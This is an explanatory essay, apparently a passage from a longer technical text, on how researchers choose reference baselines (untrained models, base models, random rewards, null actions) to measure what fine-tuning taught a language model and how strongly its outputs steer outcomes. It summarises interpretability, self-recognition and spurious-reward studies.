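The clearest demonstration comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network. A *sparse autoencoder* is a smaller network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activity using units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each latent stands for a recognisable concept. To test this at scale, they have a language model explain what activates a latent, then check whether a model given that explanation can tell which highlighted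 tokens really activate it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In this table, an *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
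|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the weights from before the first training step |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | They replaced every weight matrix with noise that had the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained embeddings |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token new random embeddings every time it occurred |

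For the largest model, the explanation scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activity showed broadly the same pattern.

The control is the only version where a word has no consistent representation, and the only one that fails. So the scores seem to depend largely on whether words can be identified from the network's activity, which is still possible with random weights. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activate each latent. In the trained model, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the randomised models they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. The trained models probably did contain more abstract features, but the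 usual scores didn't reflect them.

The results also show that "untrained" needs a precise definition. The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, possibly because they kept the overall scale of the trained weights. The version with trained embeddings kept even more from training, since those embeddings were learned from the corpus. The step-0 model is the cleanest reference of the three because it keeps nothing from training.

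### Random parts inside the measuring tool

Researchers can also use randomness to test the tool instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. In the frozen decoder baseline, they fixed the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction, and in the frozen encoder baseline, they fixed the pattern that activates each latent. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

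| Test | Frozen baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from single latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees in a space with thousands of dimensions. The unfrozen parts of every baseline also kept learning. The small gaps therefore show that these scores are poor evidence that the autoencoder found the right directions, but they don't prove that it learned nothing useful.

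An experiment on artificial data supports that reading. Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The best recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

Researchers measuring influence should run the whole procedure on an untrained model before interpreting a score. If the untrained model scores as high as the trained one, the score isn't evidence that the trained model learned anything. The measure may still reflect something real, such as structure in the prompts, but researchers can't attribute it to the policy that training produced.

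### An untrained model isn't quite uniform

An untrained network's outputs are not always uniformly random, so researchers can't assume that an untrained language model is interchangeable with a source of uniform random tokens. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that some classification networks can assign every input to the same class before any training. Whether a network does this depends on the data, its preprocessing, and design choices such as the network's depth and activation functions.

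Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, found a similar effect in language models. They gave untrained models thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded the most probable next token after each. In a version of GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token out of about 50,000 was the most probable after 4% to 10% of the sequences. Changing the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights, changed which token this was. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, where the token that most often ranked first did so after less than 0.1% of sequences.

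This happens because some layers use a function that treats positive and negative values differently, which pushes the internal vectors for unrelated texts towards a shared direction. Attention layers, which combine information from different positions, strengthen the effect but don't produce it on their own. Tokens whose own vectors happen to point in the shared direction then get the highest scores.

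These results are compatible with the finding in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) that Pythia models start out with almost uniform output probabilities, because Li and colleagues counted which token was most probable, not how probable it was. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives each token a probability of 0.002%. A token with a probability of 0.003% could be the most probable every time, yet sampling at temperature one would produce it only about once in 33,000 draws.

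So an untrained model is close to uniform at temperature one and can be heavily skewed at temperature zero. Temperature zero can also make measures of responsiveness misleading. The history completely determines the output, so the mutual information between them equals the output's entropy. If no token ranks first more than 0.09% of the time, as in the LLaMA-style model, that entropy is at least 7.0 nats. The invented digit model cannot exceed 2.30 nats, because it has only ten answers. By this measure, an untrained network reading random tokens is far more responsive than a trained model answering a simple question.

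The high figure is a correct measure of mutual information, but the response is arbitrary. Researchers who measure responsiveness at temperature zero should therefore also calculate mutual information for untrained models, using the same prompts and several seeds.

### Whether the initial preferences survive training

A skew in a model's outputs could come from preferences it had before training, rather than from the corpus or fine-tuning, if those preferences survived training. Li and colleagues argue that they do survive, but their evidence shows only a faint trace. They trained models on about 10 billion tokens and compared each model's activity before and after training in the final hidden layer, which comes just before the output probabilities. The correlations were small, though higher on average than for models that started from a different seed. Using a statistical test, they could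 match each trained model to its starting point.

The same test linked Llama 2 to versions that developers had fine-tuned on up to 500 billion tokens. Those versions started from the finished base model, so the traces that survived fine-tuning could have come from pretraining. None of these tests showed that a trained model still outputs unusually often the token it output most often before training.

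In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models with a billion parameters each on the same data in the same order, varying only the initial weights. They then had classifiers guess which model had written a passage. The classifiers were right 38% to 40% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and their accuracy fell as training continued. This small difference may not be a preference that survived from the untrained models, since different initial weights can also lead training to slightly different solutions.

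For comparison, a classifier was 85% accurate at identifying which of six publicly available models had produced a text, where chance is 17%. Those models differed in architecture and training settings as well as training data, so the accuracy can't be attributed to training data alone. Still, a researcher who finds a strong preference in a fully trained model can probably rule out the initial weights as its main cause.

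### How quickly the corpus takes over

The corpus begins to shape a model's outputs very early in training. Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, trained from different seeds. The models' outputs stayed nearly uniform for about 16 training steps. By about step 256, the outputs had moved close to overall word frequencies, and models with different seeds had become more alike. The models then began to use context, at first in different ways, and the differences between seeds grew again. After about step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more similar.

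A checkpoint from around step 256, less than 0.2% of the way through Pythia's training, can therefore almost stand in for random draws matched to corpus frequency. Comparing a model with checkpoints from step 0, step 256 and the end of pretraining would roughly show how much of a skew comes from single-token frequencies and how much from everything else the model learned in pretraining.

A training corpus influences a model well beyond its word frequencies. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts about factual knowledge and compared the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near its final layer. It measured the similarity between two models as the share of tokens on either list that appeared on both. It also compared the models' lists for different prompts and subtracted the average similarity of these mismatched pairs, to remove overlap unrelated to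 the prompt. This resembles a shuffled-history control and removes most of what a fixed skew would contribute.

After the subtraction, Pythia models of different sizes, which shared training data but no weights, had an average similarity of 0.35. The average was 0.33 for fine-tuned models and their own base models, and 0.17 for models with no documented relationship. The two highest averages come from only three pairs each, but models that other organisations had trained on the same corpus also resembled Pythia closely, including one group with a different tokenizer and one with a different kind of architecture. Shared knowledge of the answers can't explain the similarity between two Pythia models at step 1,000, which was already 0.25 when the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts tested.

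Neither uniform random tokens nor an untrained model has the regularities of the training data, so a comparison with either one combines the effects of corpus statistics with those of later training. For example, two models might both answer 7 in 40% of cases when asked for a random digit, though one learned the whole preference in pretraining and the other had no preference until fine-tuning. Both would be equally far from uniform random digits and from an untrained copy. Comparing them with digits drawn at their corpus frequencies wouldn't distinguish them either, because those frequencies reflect how common 7 is in the whole corpus, not how often it follows a request for a random digit.

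## Comparing with the same model before fine-tuning

Comparing each of these two models with its own base model distinguishes them. The difference is zero for the model that learned its whole preference in pretraining, and 30 percentage points, or 0.31 nats, for the model whose base model gave every digit equally often.

Comparing with the base model is the most direct control for corpus statistics, because the base model learned from the same corpus and has the same architecture and tokenizer. Its predictions also depend on the preceding tokens, which corpus frequencies and random tokens don't. If people avoid repeating digits when they try to write random sequences, a base model that has learned this will avoid repeats in the same places as the fine-tuned model, so the habit cancels out in the comparison.

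The usual measure is the token-level KL divergence after a history $h$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_0$ is the base model. In Ansari's example, fine-tuning raised the probability that Gemma 3 4B answers 17 from 0.031 to 0.9996. If we record only whether the answer is 17, the divergence is 3.47 nats.

Both models need the same prompt, and researchers normally compare them at temperature one. At temperature zero, the base model gives one token all the probability, so the divergence is infinite whenever the fine-tuned model can produce a different token.

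### Whose text supplies the prefixes

To measure the divergence over a whole answer, a researcher has to choose the text that comes before each token, called the *prefix*. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prefixes that the altered model writes from prefixes that the reference model writes. Its method alters a model without retraining it, by adding vectors to the model's internal activity just before the model computes the token probabilities. The paper's reference model is instruction-tuned rather than only pretrained, but the distinction applies to any pair of models.

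When the altered model writes the prefixes, the token-level divergences add up to the divergence between the two distributions of whole answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. If the reference model generates the prefixes instead, the sum measures how differently the altered model would continue them.

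The two sums can differ greatly. Suppose a base model opens 10% of its replies with a recommendation, and fine-tuning raises this to 90%. After opening with a recommendation, the base model names two brands equally often, while the fine-tuned model names one of them 90% of the time. After any other opening, the two models continue identically.

| Who writes the prefixes | Divergence in the opening (nats) | Divergence in the brand (nats) | Total (nats) |
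|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1.758 | 0.331 | 2.089 |
| Base model | 1.758 | 0.037 | 1.795 |

The preference for one brand gets nine times as much weight when the prefixes come from the fine-tuned model, because that model reaches the point of naming a brand nine times as often. An auditor who used only the base model's text could easily overlook the preference. But the fine-tuned model's text seldom includes situations that the model avoids, so an auditor who used only that text could miss even a complete change in its behaviour there.

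Entesari and colleagues proved that the choice hardly matters for very small alterations. The gradient of their penalty, which is computed from the reference model's prefixes, matches that of the full divergence except for an error that shrinks with the square of the alteration. The proof doesn't cover large alterations, which can include fine-tuning.

Their own measurements use reference prefixes. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, their method produced a total divergence of 48 nats, compared with 304 for a competing method and 162 for the same kind of alteration without a penalty. They note that these are not divergences between whole answers. The differences are so large that the ranking is probably informative, but the true totals could be higher or lower.

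A researcher with access to both the original and fine-tuned models can have each model write answers, then score all the answers with both models. Reporting the results separately for each model's answers shows whether fine-tuning mainly changed how the model responds to familiar text or also led it to write new kinds of text.

### Certainty on a model's own text

A fine-tuned model's behaviour can depend heavily on the source of its prefixes. In self-recognition experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was far more certain on its own chat answers than on web text (medians of 0.02 and 1.74 nats), but the base model had no comparable gap between its own text and text from elsewhere.

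That result rules out sampling alone as the explanation for the gap. A model usually draws tokens it considers likely, so any model might become more certain as it reads its own output. If this were enough to produce the gap, the base model should have it too.

When five models each read answers from all five, each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. This makes it unlikely that one model's text is easier for everyone, because all five readers would then have had the lowest entropy on that model's text. If each reader's lowest entropy fell on one of the five writers at random, the chance that all five readers would have it on their own answers would be 1 in 3,125.

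Asvin G. and Lindsey summarise the effect as an entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text, far less than the ratio between the two medians, 0.02 and 1.74. Most of the gap between the medians therefore probably comes from the kind of text, and a smaller part from who wrote it. The effect grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, so an experiment on small models could miss it.

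To find where in training the effect begins, Asvin G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3, an open family of models, through its stages of fine-tuning. Some self-recognition was already present after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both stages used text from other sources, so a model doesn't need to train on its own outputs to acquire the effect, which surprised them. They suggest that fine-tuning makes the model more confident about chat answers, so that more of its own tokens are unsurprising, and that each unsurprising token makes it more confident about the next one. They don't claim that this fully explains the effect.

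They tested the role of surprise by adding a single token to a fixed text and measuring the entropy before and after. If $H$ is the entropy before, $\Delta H$ is the change, and $S$ is the surprise of the added token (the negative logarithm of its probability), the results approximately fit a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

When a model samples its own tokens, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero and $\beta$ gives the typical change. The slope $a$ was similar for the fine-tuned model on chat prompts, the fine-tuned model on web text and the base model on web text. But $\beta$ was strongly negative on chat prompts and close to zero in the other two cases. In a chat, the fine-tuned model became more certain even when the added token was no less surprising than expected.

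These three cases don't include the base model on chat prompts, so the negative $\beta$ could come from fine-tuning or partly from the chat format itself. The slope has better support, because the model's output entropy rose when the researchers altered its internal activity along directions associated with higher surprise.

The result of the internal comparison also depends on the text used. On web text, the directions that encode surprise and entropy in the fine-tuned model mostly resembled those in the base model, with average cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.74 for all but one of the eight quantities. On the fine-tuned model's own chat answers, all eight similarities were negative. Comparing the two models only on web text would make fine-tuning's effect on these representations look much smaller than it was.

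The base model is also a useful control for the planning result. When the researchers forced answers to start with words like "Haggis is", the fine-tuned model was less certain about the following text after the open request to think of a food than after a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the forced opening narrowed down what it might write about. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction for the fine-tuned model. The caption of the corresponding figure, the abstract and the surrounding discussion all agree on the direction given here, so the sentence is probably a slip.)

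The fine-tuned model could also report when someone else had written the start of its answer (a forced opening), apparently through a separate mechanism. The researchers replaced the model's stored representation of the user's open request with its representation of a request for the forced opening's topic. This lowered the probability of reporting a forced opening from between 0.56 and 0.99 across five subject areas to below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the other. The part of the replacement related to surprise and entropy had no effect on the report.

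Several of these experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the others used models much less capable than frontier models. The prompts were simple, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents, whose histories mix their own text with web pages and software tool output. A model's behavior is hard to predict when the source of its history changes every few lines.

### Why pretraining ignores consequences

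A base model is a natural reference for steering because pretraining gives it no incentive to choose a token for its effects. The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property *consequence-blindness*. The corpus is fixed before training starts, and each prediction is followed by the token that came next in the corpus, so a prediction can't change the text that follows it.

In a thought experiment that two researchers proposed in 2022, the word "this" appears 10,000 times in a corpus. Ordinary English follows it 9,999 times. Once, it is followed by a strange string of symbols and then a long run of the letter *a*, which is very easy to predict. A model that steered towards easy text would output the symbols often. But training loss is lowest when the model gives the symbols a probability of 0.01% after "this". A higher probability would worsen its predictions in the 9,999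 ordinary cases without adding any easy text to the corpus.

A consequence-blind model can still look ahead. To predict a chess player's next move, it may need to work out how the opponent would reply. The blog post also argues that pretraining rewards a transformer for preparing information early that only later predictions will use. Its author helped train four ordinary transformers and four that lacked this incentive. Removing the incentive reduced performance only a little in the smallest models and more in the larger ones, but the experiments were preliminary and their figures weren't published. So evidence that a model plans its text isn't enough to show that it is steering, because a purely predictive model should do some planning too.

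Fine-tuning on a model's own outputs changes what training rewards. Each token the model samples becomes part of the context for later tokens, which affect the finished answer's score. If answers that begin with a short plan score higher, training makes the plan more likely because of its results.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a card game. A player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a first choice of hearts wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. So the best strategy is to play diamonds every round.

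Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and we then ask it to play as a winner would. An eighth of the random players win by choosing diamonds three times, and a quarter start with hearts and win. The model therefore starts with diamonds only a third of the time. It would win every game it started with diamonds, because a winner who starts with diamonds must continue with them. But its first choice reflects how the random players would continue, and after diamonds they would usually make a mistake.

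If we retrain the model on its own games and again ask it to play as a winner, this error shrinks. Starting with diamonds now always leads to a win, while hearts still win half the time, so the odds of choosing diamonds double with each round of retraining:

| Rounds of retraining | Starts with diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |

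Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to the best strategy in the limit, and their experiments with small transformers on simple games supported this. We always ask the model to play as a winner, so its aim is the same in every row. It still diverges further from the base model as its predictions begin to match its own later play. A large divergence is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning gave a model a new goal.

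Retraining also corrects a different mistake. For example, a model might learn from an expert trader's decisions without seeing the private information behind them. The expert always made a profit, so the model predicts a profit after any trade, even one it picks at random. Training on the results of its own trades teaches it that many of them lose money. A comparison with the base model would also count this correction as an effect of fine-tuning, which is accurate, but the correction has little to do with steering.

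### A 2022 test for steering

The thought experiment about "this" came from researchers who also ran one of the first tests for steering in fine-tuned models. They compared four of OpenAI's InstructGPT models with the GPT-3 base models. Each prompt told the model to choose with equal probability between two answers, one harmless and the other false or offensive. The answers began with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and the researchers measured only the probability of each label.

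The researchers expected a model that considers only the next token to treat the two labels equally, since neither is offensive, whereas one that considers the later text might avoid the label that leads to the offensive answer. Over more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four fine-tuned models favoured the harmless answer's label. The base models split their probability almost evenly, as the fine-tuned models did when both answers were of the same kind. The researchers also varied the order of the answers, which helps to rule out a preference for a particular letter.

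They soon recognised that the result didn't show what they had hoped, because the offensive answer was already in the prompt, right beside its label. A model could learn to avoid labels near offensive text without its choice depending on what it would have to write next. They planned a follow-up comparing prompts that required only the label with prompts that required the model to repeat the whole answer. Stronger avoidance when the model had to repeat the answer would be better evidence that its choice depended on the later text.

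Commenters questioned whether even this would be enough. One pointed out that a base model would also avoid the offensive answer if its prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive, because it would be predicting what such an assistant would say. Fine-tuning could have the same effect as adding that description to every prompt, and the label test can't distinguish this from a learned concern for consequences.

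Another objection was that predicting the next token and predicting the whole text are not really alternatives. The probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor already takes later words into account. A commenter gave the example of choosing between "a" and "an", which requires a model to anticipate the next word. The researchers replied that such anticipation still serves to predict the immediate token. They wanted to find a model that accepts a worse prediction now for a better result later.

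Despite these objections, the base model comparison still supports a narrower conclusion, that fine-tuning probably introduced the preference for harmless answers, regardless of whether the model learned a character, a dislike of certain labels or something closer to a plan. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the base models may have followed the instructions poorly and ignored both answers. The statistical evidence was also weaker than the number of prompts suggests, because the researchers had combined about 32 sets of answers with about 25 templates. Most of the models described as "fine-tuned with reinforcement learning" had instead learned from demonstrations and highly rated samples.

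### Gains from random rewards

Comparing a model's test scores before and after fine-tuning seems to show what the training taught it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that this can be badly misleading. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and rewarded it in five different ways. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 49.4% by the following amounts:

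| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Models from other families (Llama and OLMo2) usually improved little or got worse without informative rewards.

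Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code to reason through the problem in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with spurious rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code.

This habit can't account for the whole gain. Even if every answer had contained code, and the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Training with random rewards must also have improved accuracy within at least one of these two kinds of answer, or the additional code answers must have been unusually accurate.

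In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can strengthen a habit because *clipping*, a rule in the GRPO training method, favours behaviour that is already common. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. Clipping limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

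*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal, and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. It instead proposes that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. The review considers the question open, partly because the competing studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

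Some of the apparent gains may come from testing the original model poorly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower accuracy for the starting model than official or standardised tests had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Training may have taught these models to put answers in the expected format or to finish within the length limit, which better prompts could also have achieved. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but a model that has learned to reason better should still beat those scores.

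According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training. A researcher measuring KL divergence should give both models the same prompt, but one measuring what a model learned from fine-tuning should also look for the prompt and settings under which the base model performs best.

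The same check applies to *self-reflection*, in which a model stops to question or correct its reasoning. If the base model already does this, even occasionally, reinforcement learning may have made self-reflection more frequent without creating it. Shao and colleagues connect their results with a broader hypothesis that reinforcement learning, at the scale of open research projects, mostly brings out abilities that pretraining already produced. Researchers can test whether the behaviour was new by comparing how often it occurs before and after reinforcement learning, but not by comparing final scores.

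### Memorised answers and fresh problems

Random rewards may also improve a model's score because the test problems were in its pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* cites a check for this *contamination*, in which the model gets the first 60% of a problem and tries to reproduce the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems this way, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included many of the problems, perhaps with their solutions. Training could then raise its score by making it more likely to recall those solutions.

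*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which proposed this explanation, tested it by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps that no model could have seen. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random or wrong rewards, and collapsed when the correct rewards were inverted.

Results on other fresh questions support the same conclusion. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On the previous year's competition, random rewards had added 10.2 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorisation on MATH-500 after training with spurious rewards, but only a marginal gain on LiveMathBench, a benchmark with less evidence of contamination. Training improved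 answers to the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, so the content of the rewards probably contributed little to this small gain.

But contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B from pretraining and from *mid-training*, a later stage of next-token training on a selected mixture with more task-related material.

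At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Training with correct rewards then raised its score by 79.5 points on average, while training with random rewards raised it by 4.3. After only 5 billion more tokens, at the start of mid-training, the model solved 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Results varied widely between runs, with four of the eight ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect did not last. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

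These results conflict less with *Reasoning or Memorization?* than they seem to. Both studies found that random rewards have erratic effects on fresh arithmetic, so a run will sometimes turn out very well. The best run is a poor guide to the effect of random rewards, because choosing it by its test score uses the correct answers that those rewards were supposed to exclude. Mao and colleagues report averages, which avoid this problem.

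In another experiment, they found that the starting model matters even when the training material is identical. They saved answers from two checkpoints, one at the end of pretraining and one at the start of mid-training, and assigned the answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. On the later checkpoint's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Both checkpoints trained on the same answers and rewards, so the difference in their gains must come from what the later checkpoint had already learned.

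The prompt also supplied some of the useful information. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised accuracy in one run from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, none of 32 runs exceeded 23%. The instruction may have brought out relevant behaviour that training then made more common. It can't have taught the model to solve the problems, because the questions had been removed.

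Wrong labels also affect some models more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the training labels were wrong. Llama's results got worse once half the labels were wrong, but its training rewards hardly changed, so it was apparently learning the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

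To credit a gain to a particular reward, a researcher should train a second copy of the base model with random rewards and otherwise identical settings. Comparing the trained model with the base model shows how much changed during training, and comparing it with the second copy shows how much of that change depended on the reward. Both comparisons need several runs and some problems written after the model's training data was collected.

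### When the base model has already read the chats

The main weakness of this reference, which the placebo can't fix, is that recent base models are often trained on conversations with chatbots and other text written by language models. The base model may therefore already have the behaviour that the researcher wants to attribute to fine-tuning.

Suppose an assistant recommends a product in 50% of its replies, and a base model trained only on human writing would do so in 10%. The assistant's actual base model does so in 40%, because its training data includes many replies from an earlier version of the assistant. The difference between the assistant and its actual base model is 10 percentage points, which is the correct figure for the latest round of fine-tuning. But another 30 points come from the earlier version's fine-tuning, through the training data, and an auditor could mistake them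 for a pattern in human writing.

Model-written text in pretraining data also weakens the argument that base models don't account for the consequences of their outputs. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that language models will produce a growing share of this data, so a model may be learning to predict text correlated with its own behaviour. It isn't clear what a model learns from predicting something like itself. The post's author also says that larger base models often work out that they are generating text. Some commenters doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration. In experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no entropy gap. This is evidence against the claim for that model, although a model might recognise its own text without becoming more certain.

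Contamination of the reference matters less when the base model shows no trace of an effect that is strong in the fine-tuned model, because chat transcripts in the corpus can't have produced that effect alone. The comparison is most likely to mislead when the two models look alike, because this could mean either that fine-tuning did nothing or that the base model had already learned the behaviour from another chatbot.

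Using an earlier checkpoint can help, particularly one from before mid-training, because developers may add more text resembling the final tasks during that stage. For example, OLMo-2's arithmetic score rose from 2.5% to 13.5% between the end of pretraining and the first mid-training checkpoint, before any reinforcement learning. Using the mid-training checkpoint as the reference would attribute this gain to the base model rather than to later training. A much earlier checkpoint would have been trained on less chat text but would also predict human writing less well, so the comparison would again mix corpus statistics with the effects of fine-tuning.

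Researchers can also use a base model such as Pythia, whose corpus predates modern chatbots. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and some effects of fine-tuning barely appear in small models. When a corpus is open, researchers can search it for chat transcripts and, if they can afford it, train another base model without them. For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the corpus nor the base model, so they have to choose a reference that requires only the finished system.

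## Comparing with doing nothing

A researcher can replace the model's output with a null action, such as silence or a fixed neutral token, without access to the model's weights, a base model or the training corpus. The researcher only needs to control what the user or the surrounding software receives. If 30% of users buy a product after an assistant's message and 5% buy it when the assistant sends nothing, the message raises the purchase rate by 25 percentage points.

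Those 25 points include the effects of everything in the message, whether the model learned it in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

### When nobody is playing

A forum discussion about the limits of optimisation shows how much a null reference can differ from a random one. It began with a theorem. Suppose an agent's outputs affect an outcome through some chain of events, and the chain works the same way whoever produces the outputs. Then

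$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outcome} \,\|\, \text{reference outcome}) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{outputs} \,\|\, \text{reference outputs})$$

The discussion's example of this was an online game that accepts 10,000 on-or-off inputs per second, so a player makes 36 million binary choices in an hour. Anything the player can reliably bring about must therefore already have had a chance of at least 1 in $2^{36{,}000{,}000}$.

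A reader objected that this assumes random key presses as the reference, whereas the game receives no input when a player walks away. The reply was that the reference means whatever would happen without the optimiser, and that the theorem doesn't cover where this distribution comes from. One participant wanted something in between, such as a player acting on instinct, which a researcher might model with n-gram statistics of real players' inputs. For a language model, a base model comes close to this.

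An invented game shows the size of the disagreement. A player has ten chances to press a key, and random input presses it half the time. In one room, any press opens a door, which otherwise opens by itself 1% of the time. In another room, any press wakes a sleeping guard.

| What the player does | Influence against random input (bits) | Influence against no input (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the key, and the door opens | 0.001 | 6.6 |
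| Stays still, and the guard sleeps on | 10 | 0 |

Compared with random input, opening the door counts for little, because random input nearly always opens it, while staying still counts for a lot, because random input nearly always wakes the guard. The null reference, which compares the player with doing nothing, reverses both judgements. It is better for finding out what the player changed, but it can't detect deliberate restraint, so an assistant that withholds a warning would score zero against silence, whatever its reasons.

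A null action gives one output a probability of 1 and every other output 0, so the model's KL divergence from it is infinite unless the model always does nothing too. The theorem is still true, but an infinite divergence makes its upper limit infinite, which rules nothing out.

Swapping the two distributions gives a finite number, $-\ln \pi(\text{null} \mid h)$, but it isn't useful because it depends on how improbable the chosen null token is under the model. The result is 6.9 nats for a token with probability 0.001 and 20.7 nats for a token with probability one in a billion.

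The researcher therefore has to compare later outcomes. The divergence between the messages and silence is infinite, but the divergence between purchase rates of 30% with a message and 5% without one is 0.47 bits. This divergence also becomes infinite if the outcome never occurs under the null action, as when users can buy only through a link in the assistant's message. In that case, the researcher can still use the difference in rates.

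### An attempt to avoid null actions

The independent researcher behind the 2024 sequence experiment had earlier tried to define optimisation without a null action. He objected that null actions are usually poorly defined and that the result depends on which one is chosen. He also wanted a definition that would work for a single action and, eventually, without probabilities or a fixed time.

He instead divided a system into two parts and broke the correlation between them. In the first version of his thermostat model, the thermostat is on high in a cold room, on low in a warm one and off in a hot one. After one step, the system had 1.1 bits less entropy with these pairings than with random ones. For a thermostat that anticipated the change in temperature, the difference was 2.2 bits.

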